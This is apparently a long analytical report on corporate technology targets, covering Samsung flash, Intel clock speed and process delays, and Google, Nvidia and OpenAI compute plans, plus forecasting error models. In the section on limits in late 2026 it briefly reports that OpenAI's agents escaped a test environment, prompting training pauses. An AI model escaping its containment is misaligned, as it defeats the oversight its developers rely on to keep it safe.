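Samsung's neat record depends on counting each chip in the year the company announced it had developed it, which was before customers could buy it. Samsung announced the 32-gigabit chip in 2006 and promised it for 2007. In 2007 it announced the 64-gigabit chip and claimed an eighth success, but planned to start mass production only in the second half of 2009. The doubling took one year by announcement date but about two years by planned delivery date, and this gap was the first visible sign of trouble.

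At the time, a Samsung official told Kim that the new manufacturing technique could reach 20-nanometre circuits "without additional investment". Hwang had forecast yearly doubling until 2010, then extended the forecast to 2012, which required a chip of about 2,000 gigabits. Gray et al. found this "hard to credit", but said people should be prepared for it because Samsung had delivered so far.

It did not get there with the same kind of chip. According to TechInsights (2019), the flat flash chip that Samsung eventually made on a 14-nanometre process held 128 gigabits, only twice as much as the 2007 chip. Yearly doubling would have required 256 gigabits by 2009, so the yearly pace ended in 2008 or 2009 unless Samsung made a much larger flat chip on a coarser process. The 14-nanometre chip held a quarter of what Hwang's first forecast implied for 2010 and a sixteenth of what the extended forecast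 implied for 2012.

Flash makers then began stacking memory cells in layers. By 2019 they had chips with 64 and 96 layers and plans for as many as 256. Flash memory kept improving by this different method, but a forecast that extended Hwang's line would have been far too high in the meantime.

### The 4-gigahertz Pentium

Intel's pursuit of clock speed lasted much longer. The 8088 processor of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz (5 million steps a second), and the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (3.8 billion). Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, describes a more than 750-fold rise in 25 years, or a doubling about every two years and seven months.

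Intel's management had dated plans for the next steps. A 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 was due at the end of 2004, and a new version of the chip, code-named Tejas, in 2005. The plan unravelled within six months:

- In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and a related server chip and brought forward its first dual-core processors, which put two processors on one piece of silicon, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*.
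- In July it told customers that the 4-gigahertz chip would arrive in early 2005 instead.
- In October it cancelled that chip too.

Intel explained little about why it cancelled the 4GHz Pentium. One spokesman gave no specific reason except that "it's the right decision", according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). Another told The Register, in *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004), that the company had been moving away from pure speed for two or three years. But the chief executive, Craig Barrett, took the cancellation seriously enough to apologise for it in front of 4,000 people at a conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*.

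Outsiders described the cause more plainly. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* quotes IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying, "Classical scaling is dead." Some parts of a transistor were by then only five or six layers of atoms thick, and current leaked through them, producing heat even when the transistor was off.

A 4-gigahertz chip was still possible despite the heat, and hobbyists were running Pentium 4s at 6 gigahertz. In CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium*, the analyst Dean McCarron says that Intel could probably have made one, but that testing it to work in all conditions would have cost far more than the chip earned. With dual-core chips due in 2005, he expected Intel to sell only a few thousand. The target ended when physical limits made the next step too expensive to be worth taking.

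The miss looked small at first, since 3.8 gigahertz is only 5 per cent short of 4. The Register expected Intel to pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but Intel's top clock speed stayed near that level for many years. Extending the 25-year trend from 2004 would have produced a forecast of about 54 gigahertz for 2014, about 14 times too high.

The Register also argues that the race for speed made Intel slow to adopt dual-core designs, low-power chips and 64-bit processors, all of which rivals offered first. If so, staying on target displaced other work that Intel's engineers could have done, a loss that would not appear in any budget for clock speed.

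### Intel's 10-nanometre process

On Intel's two-year schedule, its 10-nanometre process was due in 2016. It arrived about three years late, five years after the 14-nanometre one.

Intel had also planned to increase density 2.7-fold in two years instead of the usual twofold. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, that gain would have taken almost three years, which is a plausible reason for the delay. The larger step also made up for part of the delay. Five years at the old pace would have brought 5.7-fold growth, so Intel's 2.7-fold gain left it about one doubling short.

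There had been signs beforehand. At the conference around 2011, another speaker said that the technology would get tougher after the 22-nanometre generation and that "the two year cycle is fading fast". According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, the 14-nanometre process then came a year late, and the first version of the 10-nanometre process was a failure. Intel's first shipment dates hardly show the 14-nanometre delay, presumably because a company can ship a few chips long before its factories make them well.

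Brian Krzanich, a former chief executive of Intel, cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent for the slowdown. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* quotes him as calling it "a natural part of the history of Moore's law". This made Intel's difficulties sound industry-wide, but TSMC and Samsung claimed to be keeping pace, and both overtook Intel.

In 2021 Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised five processes in four years. *Intel 18A*, a draft encyclopedia article, lists them as Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. Intel 7 was a renamed version of the 10-nanometre process, and Intel cancelled 20A before volume production. That leaves three new processes, the last of which reached the market in 2025. This was still much faster than Intel's pace in the previous decade, but a forecaster who counted five new processes would have overcounted by two.

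18A reached the market on time, but it had yield problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* (2026), its yields were low and unpredictable in early 2025, and Intel expected them to reach normal industry levels only in 2027. In June, Intel (2026) reported that an improved version, 18A-P, had entered risk production (early manufacturing, before the process has fully qualified) on the date Intel had given customers a year earlier. In July, TechSpot (2026) relayed analysts' reports that Intel had solved the yield problems.

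In November Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for its 18A process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Tan put the yield at 70 per cent but didn't say which measure he meant. Chip size alone makes a big difference. If flaws land at random and 70 per cent of one-square-centimetre chips work, only about 12 per cent of chips six times as large will work (0.7^6).

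In July 2025, Intel said it might drop 14A, the process after 18A, if no outside customers adopted it, according to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025). A year later, the company reported that flaws in 14A were falling faster than expected, and TechSpot gives 2028 or 2029 as the date for outside customers. Under the old two-year schedule, Intel built the next process and expected customers to follow. The date now depends on customers as well as engineering, so a forecaster should track orders along with technical progress.

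### One firm's failure or the industry's

A record of one company's products can't show whether the technology slowed down or only the company did. To find out, we can plot each year's best product from any company.

Judging by the plot, roughly half of Intel's slowdown at the 10-nanometre process was its own, and the other half was shared across the industry. Intel's process was about as dense as its competitors' 7-nanometre ones, which *The Globalized Industry* dates to 2018. The industry's best density therefore rose about 2.7-fold between 2014 and 2018, while Intel took five years to make the same gain. That is a doubling every 2.8 years for the industry and every 3.5 for Intel, compared with every two years before. This split rests on a single step and approximate dates, so I wouldn't rely on the exact proportions. But it rules out both that Moore's Law had ended and that only Intel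 had slowed down.

Clock speed was different, because no competitor kept up the old rate of growth. IBM's technologists faced the same leakage as Intel's. The major flash makers all turned to stacked layers, so yearly doubling on flat chips probably ended because the technology had reached a limit, even though the target had been Samsung's. In both cases a forecaster would have been wrong to expect a rival to continue the old trend.

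### Whether targeted trends end more abruptly

In the simple model of research effort, if a company freezes its budget, growth slows gradually, with the doubling time rising from two years to 3.4 over a decade. If it halves the budget instead, the growth rate halves at once. A target can raise spending far above what the company would otherwise have chosen, so spending can drop further when the company abandons the target. This is the best reason to expect targeted trends to end abruptly.

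Intel's clock speed fits this pattern, since growth that had lasted 25 years nearly stopped within months after the company moved its engineers to dual-core chips. The other cases fit less well. Density at the leading edge kept growing after 2014, though more slowly, and flash makers found another way to keep improving.

Trends can also break suddenly when nobody has made them targets. In the 1970s, growth in components per chip slowed at once when Intel's new memory failed, and there is no good evidence that Intel was then under orders to double the number every year.

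Hard disks are the most useful comparison. Chen (2015), in *Moore's Law Turns 50*, writes that storage density grew by 50 to 100 per cent every 12 to 18 months until about 2007 or 2008, then slowed markedly. IBM set its own engineers a target in 1990, but this couldn't bind its competitors. Chen blames the slowdown on the physics of the magnetic layers and a shrinking market, which led companies to cut budgets and staff and back fewer, safer projects. He doesn't mention any plan shared between disk makers, though in such a short article that is only weak evidence that none existed. If there was none, disks show that a trend can slow sharply without a shared plan, provided that funding shrinks just as the work gets harder.

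Three failed targets are too few to show how often failed targets end abruptly. Even if all three had ended abruptly and had been picked at random, the result would be consistent with a true share as low as 37 per cent (0.37³ is about 0.05). They weren't picked at random, and two come from the same company. People remember the Pentium because its cancellation was sudden and its maker apologised, but hardly anyone remembers a goal that a company quietly stopped mentioning. A proper test would list every dated goal that chipmakers published in some year, say 2000, and follow them all to the end.

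### Warning signs and false alarms

The failures do suggest what to watch for, but most of the signs have also appeared when a trend was healthy.

| Sign | Before a slowdown | When the trend went on |
|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps rising for the same growth | Chips, before the slowdown of the 2010s | Chips, for four decades before that |
| A product or process slips by months or a year | Intel's 4-gigahertz chip and its 14-nanometre process | Chipmakers missed the MicroTech 2000 dates by about a year while the industry sped up |
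| Experts doubt the pace | The speaker around 2011 on the two-year cycle; Gray et al. on flash | Many experts disputed the 1994 roadmap, and the industry beat it |
| The company promotes another measure | Intel, in the two or three years before it gave up on clock speed | Moore's Law moved from memory chips to processors and continued |
| The gap between announcement and mass production widens | Samsung's flash chips, 2006–2007 | No example among these cases |

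Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that whenever people claim Moore's Law has hit the wall, someone finds a way around it. This has happened often enough that any one sign of the trend ending is weak evidence.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how weak a warning sign can be as evidence that a trend is about to break. Suppose a trend has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in any year, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of the years before a break and 20 per cent of other years. In 100 years we would expect the sign four times before a break (80 per cent of 5) and 19 times as a false alarm (20 per cent of 95). Seeing it therefore raises the chance of a break from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent (4 in 23).

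A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to about 46 per cent, but the signs usually aren't independent. An engineering problem that delays a product also gives experts a reason to doubt the trend and the company a reason to talk about something else, so three signs may all come from one problem. The best second sign comes from a different source, such as a cut in the research budget or a rival that stops at the same point.

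## AI computing targets in force in 2025 and 2026

Google's compute target, like Intel's order of 1983, specifies a rate and comes from the person in charge of meeting it. In November 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, told staff that Google had to double its capacity to serve AI users every six months. His slide included the phrase "the next 1000x in 4-5 years", according to Gizmodo's *Google Exec Claims Company Needs to Double Its AI Serving Capacity*. Nvidia has committed to releasing a new chip every year, and OpenAI states its plans in dollars and gigawatts.

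### Two rates on one slide

Doubling every six months multiplies capacity by 2^8 = 256 in four years and by 2^10 = 1,024 in five. Reaching 1,000 in four years would require doubling every 4.8 months (48 / log₂ 1,000). The six-month rate therefore fits only the five-year end of the slide's range, which falls in late 2030. A capacity forecast for late 2029 would be almost four times as high if it used the four-year date instead of the six-month rate.

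Either rate is very fast by the standards of chips. At Moore's 1975 rate, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years. Google can aim for that increase in five years because its target covers much more than chips.

### What counts as serving capacity

CNBC, which obtained Vahdat's presentation, first reported that Google had to double its "compute". It changed the word to "serving" capacity after a Google spokesperson complained that the original headline suggested doubling chips or megawatts. Fortune distinguishes serving capacity, which is the ability to answer users' requests, from the infrastructure used to train models.

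We can measure a company's serving capacity by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) it can process each second. This is roughly N × s × u / c, where N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed that does useful work, and c is the amount of calculation per token. Suppose (with invented numbers) that in one year a company installs 40 per cent more chips, makes the average chip 50 per cent faster, raises the useful share from 40 to 48 per cent, and cuts the calculation per token by three eighths. Its capacity grows by 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.6, or about fourfold, which is two doublings in a year with only 40 per cent more chips.

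The useful share of computing matters a lot in large systems. In an October 2026 interview, Vahdat dismissed a chip's peak speed as a vanity metric and preferred what he calls goodput, according to 张's Chinese report, *谷歌AI基建主管谈*. He said something is always broken in a group of 100,000 AI chips. Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop all of them and send them back to the last saved point. They then spend time repeating work instead of making progress.

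Vahdat also said in the interview that software probably contributes at least as much to capacity as hardware does. If the two contribute equally, each supplies one of the two doublings a year. Hardware capacity, which includes both more chips and better ones, would then grow 32-fold in five years, while total capacity would grow 1,024-fold. Treating Google's target as a hardware forecast would therefore overestimate hardware capacity by a factor of 32, even if Google met the target exactly.

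### The same cost and the same power

Vahdat told staff that Google had to deliver the thousandfold increase "for essentially the same cost and increasingly, the same power". Taken literally, this is a harder target than the doubling, because it rules out buying a thousand times as many chips. The slide makes sense only as a comparison with Google's own present capacity, although Gizmodo adds in brackets that the comparison is with competitors.

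The Decoder reported that Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's own TPU (tensor processing unit) chips, is nearly 30 times as energy-efficient as the first TPU the company offered to cloud customers in 2018. A 30-fold gain in seven years is a doubling every 17 months, which would give about an 11-fold gain in five years. A thousandfold gain on the same power would need a further factor of about 90 from software and more efficient models.

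The recent record on cost is more encouraging. To quadruple capacity in a year without spending more, Google has to cut the cost of each unit of service by 75 per cent. Google says it cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 per cent during 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet is doubling its capital expenditure to a staggering $180 billion*. Sustaining that pace is harder. Cuts of 75 per cent a year would reduce unit cost about a thousandfold over five years, but cuts of 60 per cent a year would reduce it only about a hundredfold.

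Two later figures are smaller, though they aren't directly comparable. In spring 2026 Google said the cost of its main AI answers in search had fallen by 30 per cent (The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews*). In July Mark Lohmeyer, who manages Google's AI computing business, said the newest hardware cut the cost of the same work almost in half (Network World's *Q&A*). If each yearly generation of hardware halved the cost, it would supply one of the two doublings Google needs each year, and software would have to supply the other.

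### A description of demand or an order

Google's spokesperson said Vahdat "simply noted" that demand required much more capacity. That account has some merit. His slide was about "AI compute demand", and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributes 82 per cent growth in Google's cloud revenue to demand for AI infrastructure and other AI products.

But Vahdat said "must", and he was speaking to people whose work determines whether that rate is achieved. He repeated the rate in the October 2026 interview. Unlike Moore at Fairchild, he has authority over the systems that have to improve.

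Google's behavior is consistent with a mandate in some ways. In February 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend up to $185 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and by July it had raised that to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Vahdat also described what Google might do if it needed a gigawatt of power one year and the local utility could supply only 700 megawatts. To stay on schedule, it could build solar panels and batteries to cover the gap until the grid caught up.

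Google is more flexible about when it releases its chips. Vahdat said the company would consider delaying a design on its way to the factory if researchers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, found a large enough improvement to add. This willingness to delay suggests that Google's target may be serving capacity rather than the release schedule alone.

Google probably based the rate on demand and gave it to its engineers as a target, much as Intel took its rate from Japanese memory makers. The most helpful test in Intel's case was whether managers spent money to return to the trend line after a miss, but that test isn't available for Google yet.

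### A year of progress

Google reports how many tokens its models process each minute for software developers who use them through an API (a connection between programs). PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* gives the figure for the quarter before Vahdat's presentation. iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady* and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* give the two latest figures.

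| Quarter | Tokens a minute | Growth since the row above | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | 7 billion | | |
| First of 2026 | 16 billion | 2.3× in six months | 5.0 months |
| Second of 2026 | 22 billion | 1.4× in three months | 6.5 months |
| Third of 2026 | 32 billion | 1.5× in three months | 5.5 months |

Over the whole year the number grew about 4.6-fold, a doubling every five and a half months. That is slightly faster than the target.

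Tokens processed measure use, but capacity is probably growing at a similar rate because Google has little to spare. Lohmeyer said that even years-old chips were almost fully used. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October that the company was short of capacity to serve its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon (Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*).

A bigger problem is that tokens differ in how much calculation they take. If a large-model token takes ten times as much as a small-model token, a company that moves from an even split to 80 per cent small-model tokens cuts the average from 5.5 units of calculation per token to 2.8. It can then process nearly twice as many tokens without new chips or better software. A move towards larger models would do the opposite and hide real growth. Nobody outside Google can correct for this without knowing the mix of models.

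The API figure also covers only some of the tokens Google processes. The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* reports that all Google's products were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by about May 2026. At 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, the API accounted for a fifth to a third of that. Google could raise the API figure by moving chips from its own products to outside developers.

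Before the target, the wider count grew 330-fold in two years from 9.7 trillion tokens a month, doubling about every three months. Network World reported in July 2026 that Google's data centres were processing seven times as many tokens as a year before. These figures imply that the count grew roughly 47-fold in the first of the two years and sevenfold in the second.

Before Vahdat showed his slide, Google's token count was therefore growing much faster than fourfold a year, though its growth was already slowing. The fast growth came before the target, as it had come before IBM's disk order of 1990. If Google doubles its serving capacity every six months until 2030, the target may have helped keep growth from slowing further, but one year of data can't show whether it has had any effect.

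### What Alphabet spends to stay on target

Google spent about $31 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022. The midpoint of its projected range for 2026 is $200 billion, about 6.5 times as much, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Spending has recently grown faster than that, rising from about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

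Total cost is therefore not staying the same, whatever Vahdat meant by it. Some of the money goes to other uses, since Google also sells capacity to cloud customers, trains its own models, and is starting to ship TPUs to some customers' own data centres. Much of this year's spending will provide capacity only in later years. Still, spending more than doubled while API tokens grew 4.6-fold, which is at least consistent with money and efficiency each supplying about half the growth.

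If so, the half that depends on money can't last long at this rate. Spending of $200 billion, doubled every year, would reach $400 billion in 2027 and $800 billion in 2028. Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, or about $510 billion a year. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, has promised only that spending will "increase significantly" in 2027.

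Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover the spending. They brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than the company spent on buildings and equipment, although a European fine of $5.2 billion accounted for part of the shortfall. Over the second and third quarters, Alphabet raised about $62 billion from new shares and $49 billion from bonds. It ended September with $265 billion in cash and securities, so it isn't close to running out of money, but its progress towards the target now depends partly on investors who expect AI revenue to keep growing.

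### Nvidia's yearly releases

Nvidia used to release a new generation of AI chips about every two years. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would release one every year, and named Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. This target covers release dates and is separate from the company's performance claims.

| Generation | Year Nvidia announced | First shipments |
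|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2024 | Late 2024, after Nvidia corrected a flaw that lowered yields |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | Summer 2025 |
| Rubin | 2026 | August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Not yet due |

Nvidia has kept to the announced years so far, but first shipments can be tiny, as Intel's 14-nanometre process showed. Tom's Hardware reported in February 2026 that Google would be among the first to receive Vera Rubin systems later that year. These systems combine the Rubin chip with a Vera processor. By October Google had delivered a Vera Rubin cluster to the AI company Ineffable Intelligence, which Vahdat described as just a few racks. Forecasters estimating how much compute exists need the number of chips shipped, because large shipments can be late even when the first chip is on time.

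Nvidia's yearly schedule also depends on counting improved versions of existing designs as new generations. Blackwell Ultra is an improved Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra is planned as an improved Rubin. Entirely new designs are still about two years apart.

Google's schedule is similarly ambiguous. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, writes that the company went from a new TPU every two years to two processors in one year. But both 2026 processors, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, belong to the eighth generation. Lohmeyer's description, a new generation roughly every year, is safer to use in a forecast.

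A yearly release affects total capacity less than it seems to, because older chips stay in use. Vahdat puts the life of hardware at about six years. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in March 2026 that Nvidia's H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). When customers want every chip they can get, a delayed generation sets the industry back less than it would if buyers were waiting to replace their old machines.

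### OpenAI's dollars and gigawatts

OpenAI's announced totals are much larger than anything in Nvidia's schedule and harder to classify. In January 2025 it and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That autumn its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about 30 gigawatts and of $1.4 trillion to be spent over eight years. In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030.

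OpenAI's later total is less than half its earlier one, but the two cover different periods, and a fast-growing budget puts most of its spending in the later years. If OpenAI spent $1.4 trillion over eight years and its spending rose by 20 per cent a year, the first five years would take 45 per cent of the total, or about $630 billion. The two figures could therefore describe nearly the same plan, though they could also describe a real cut. Neither comes with a yearly breakdown, and without one a forecaster shouldn't treat the difference as evidence of a cut.

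By its own account, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The 2025 figure is about 6 per cent of the 30 gigawatts Altman had described. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute each year, it would reach 30 gigawatts in about two and a half years.

The agreements behind announced AI computing projects vary widely in strength. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed the capacity. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige either side to go through with the deal. A signed lease is stronger evidence that a project will be completed, and a building with a power connection is stronger still. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, began running in 2025 while construction there continued.

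OpenAI's plans also depend much more on outside money than Google's do. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI was taking on significant debt to pay for compute, and in early 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion from investors. Patel's interviewer estimated that renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that price, $110 billion would pay for eight to eleven gigawatts for one year, or two gigawatts for four or five years.

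OpenAI has a set of purchasing plans, some of them binding, rather than a rate its engineers must maintain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also publish large spending plans, but a budget isn't a compute target. If prices rise, a company can spend its whole budget and still get fewer chips than it hoped.

### What carries over from the chip roadmaps

AI companies have the same coordination problem with their suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity that chipmakers had with toolmakers. A utility won't build a power station for a data centre that may never open, and the data centre can't run without power. Vahdat says Google plans with utilities years ahead and pays for the new power lines and substations its sites need. These payments make Google's plans more believable than a published forecast could.

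Google also overlaps its designs, as House did at Intel, but on a larger scale, with five or six generations of TPU under way at once, from early ideas to chips in mass production. A design takes two years or more, and EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead.

Expecting the wrong doubling time leads to large planning errors. Over three years, doubling every six months gives 64-fold growth, while doubling every 12 months gives eightfold. If software supplies half the doublings in either case, a planner who expects the faster rate and gets the slower one will order hardware for eightfold growth and need less than threefold. A company that expected the slower rate and got the faster one would turn customers away for years.

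Google limits one part of this risk by making the 8t and 8i able to do each other's work, though less efficiently. Vahdat said that if the serving chip couldn't train models at all, Google would have to predict the demand for each kind of work over the six years the hardware lasts. This flexibility makes the chips a little slower, but it reduces the damage from a wrong forecast. Google's buildings are less flexible. It once designed data centres to suit any equipment for 20 to 30 years, but it now often designs them around particular AI hardware.

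AI computing has few buyers, as leading-edge chipmaking did after 2012. Patel's firm expected Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft to spend about $600 billion between them in 2026. As in chipmaking, having so few buyers leaves little reason to publish a shared roadmap, so outsiders see only what each company chooses to announce.

The announced targets can't simply be added together, because the companies are competing for the same supplies. Patel says Nvidia reserved manufacturing capacity at TSMC early, which left Google short. If Nvidia meets its target by taking production that Google needed, Google is less likely to meet its own. Chipmakers in the 1990s also competed, but a tool that worked for one usually became available to the others.

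Companies also fear falling behind. Pichai told staff at the November 2025 meeting that investing too little would be riskier than investing too much. The same reasoning kept chipmakers from slowing down, and it could sustain AI spending for some time after returns start to disappoint.

### Why buying capacity is different from inventing density

A target for computing capacity is easier to meet in the short run than one for transistor density. A company can double its compute by buying twice as many of the same chip, if someone will sell them, whereas a chipmaker had to discover how to double density. This explains how Google's spending could double in a year, while chip research never produced such a sudden gain.

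It also makes capacity more sensitive to a change in spending. Suppose a company's purchases have doubled every year and reached 8 units, and it owns about 16 in all. If it then keeps buying 8 a year, its stock rises to 24, 32 and 40. Growth drops from 100 to 50 per cent in the first year, then to 33 and 25, even though the company hasn't cut its budget. In the earlier model of chip research, a frozen budget slowed growth only gradually.

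This calculation leaves out improvements in chips and software, which would continue for a while, and old chips wearing out, which would make the slowdown worse. Still, it means the budget is a better early sign for AI capacity than it was for chip density, because the trend breaks if a company merely stops increasing its purchases.

Equipment takes time to arrive, so the break would come some time after the decision. Patel's interviewer pointed out that $600 billion would rent nearly 50 gigawatts for a year, far more than anyone could switch on in 2026, so much of the spending must be for later. The 50-gigawatt figure is rough, because building a data centre is a different purchase from renting one for a year. A forecaster who sees capacity growing on schedule may be seeing the result of decisions made two years earlier.

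Long contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. The total doesn't show how much is for AI or how much it would cost Alphabet to get out of the commitments. Google's cloud customers had also signed up for $514 billion of future services by mid-2026, up from $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

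That order book is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests. The Decoder notes that some of it may come from circular deals, in which Google invests in an AI company such as Anthropic and the company spends the money on Google's services. If investors lost confidence, the funding and the orders would shrink together. Marek Pokorný, an analyst quoted by iDNES.cz, says that Alphabet's accounts won't show the full cost of the new equipment until later years, so today's profits are a poor guide to whether the investment will be profitable.

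Chipmakers' customers mostly paid for chips out of the savings or sales those chips made possible. Some AI companies do too, and Google's cloud business is very profitable. But OpenAI and its suppliers are spending because they expect revenue to grow to several times today's level. The growth forecast helps them raise the money that produces the growth, so it is about as self-fulfilling as Moore's Law was and has the same weakness if people stop believing it.

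### Limits in late 2026

People close to the build-out disagree about which shortage will limit it most. Vahdat says electricity is the most fundamental shortage, and that Google seems to know how to solve the others given time. Patel says that increasing the power supply in the United States "will not be a problem". He expects shortages of memory and advanced chips to matter more, and the tightest limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

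Vahdat and Patel disagree partly because they are considering different problems. Vahdat has to connect particular sites by particular dates, and a national surplus of power does not help a data centre whose substation will not be ready for two years. Patel is asking how much the whole industry can build by the end of the decade. They could both be right, since grid connections could delay individual projects now and chip production could limit the total later.

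Building private power stations is an expensive way around the grid. Vahdat said that a data centre supplying all its own electricity would need about twice the generating capacity to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, because it could not share spare capacity with neighbours. Local opposition is another obstacle, and Gizmodo reports that some communities have kept data centres out. Google is also working on data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant, but Vahdat discusses these in connection with 2036, and Patel doubts that anyone will run AI chips in space this decade.

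Memory is scarce partly because each new chip uses more of it. The 8i has 50 per cent more high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips depend on, than the previous generation, so a fixed supply would make only two thirds as many chips for Google. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without waiting for a person, also use ordinary processors and storage, and Vahdat says demand for both has surged.

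Google is already losing sales to these shortages. Pichai said in October 2026 that its cloud business was giving up short-term revenue because Google DeepMind has first claim on capacity. EconoTimes reports that cloud capacity for 2027 is also tight. A company short of capacity could meet its serving target by cutting back on training, or the reverse, so a forecaster can infer little about one from progress on the other.

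Safety concerns now limit how developers use their compute. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. In August the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Pichai told Kantrowitz that it was reasonable to worry about such incidents, and that Google had taken longer than usual to release Gemini 4 Argon because of the model's capabilities. He also said developers would need to set aside compute to deploy their models safely.

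Such pauses hardly change how much compute exists. Even if a developer left every chip idle for two weeks, it would lose less than 4 per cent of a year's computation, and in a real pause it can use many of the chips for other work. A long pause would affect capacity more, because a developer that couldn't train or release its best models would have less revenue and less reason to buy hardware. Orders are placed two to three years ahead, so most of that effect would come in 2028 or later.

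## Turning a targeted trend into a forecast with error bars

Any forecast of AI capacity for 2028 or later needs a range as well as a central figure, because a shortage of money, power or chips could slow growth. Forecasters usually base the range on how far past growth has strayed from the trend, which works reasonably well for ordinary technologies. But when people work to meet a target, their effort can make past growth look steadier than the underlying technology. The range will then be too narrow unless the forecaster also accounts for the chance that this effort runs out.

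### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the natural logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n_t is the shock, which averages zero and has standard deviation K. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a cost that falls by 10 per cent every year has a drift of about −0.105. The same equation describes a growing quantity, such as compute, if the drift is positive.

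To make a forecast, we average the last m yearly changes and extend that average τ years from the latest figure. This random-walk method differs from fitting a straight line through the logarithms. If costs are 20 per cent above the line this year, the fitted line implies that they will return to it, whereas the random walk implies that they will stay 20 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. The random walk was the right model for Moore's 1975 forecast, because the early slowdown left his later figures permanently too high.

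The variance of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ term comes from future shocks, which are independent and each have variance K², so their variances add up to K²τ over τ years. The K²τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. The estimate of the drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ².

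With K = 0.1, m = 20 years and τ = 5 years, the variance is 0.01 × (5 + 25/20) = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25. Converting back from logarithms gives e^0.25, or a factor of about 1.28 either way. If the quantity has been doubling every two years, the forecast is 5.7-fold growth in five years, with about a two-thirds chance of landing between 4.4 and 7.3. For a 95 per cent chance we need about two standard deviations, or a factor of 1.65 either way.

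### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each possible year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only six years of data up to that point. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks carry over, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that 63 per cent of each year's shock repeats the next year, a share they chose to fit the errors. This correction raises the standard deviation in our example from 0.25 to about 0.33 and widens the range to a factor of 1.39 either way.

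The correction is rough. The carry-over they estimated from the individual records averaged only about 25 per cent, and they doubt that one figure fits every technology. Leaving out 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved also makes the test slightly too easy, because a forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will stop improving. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

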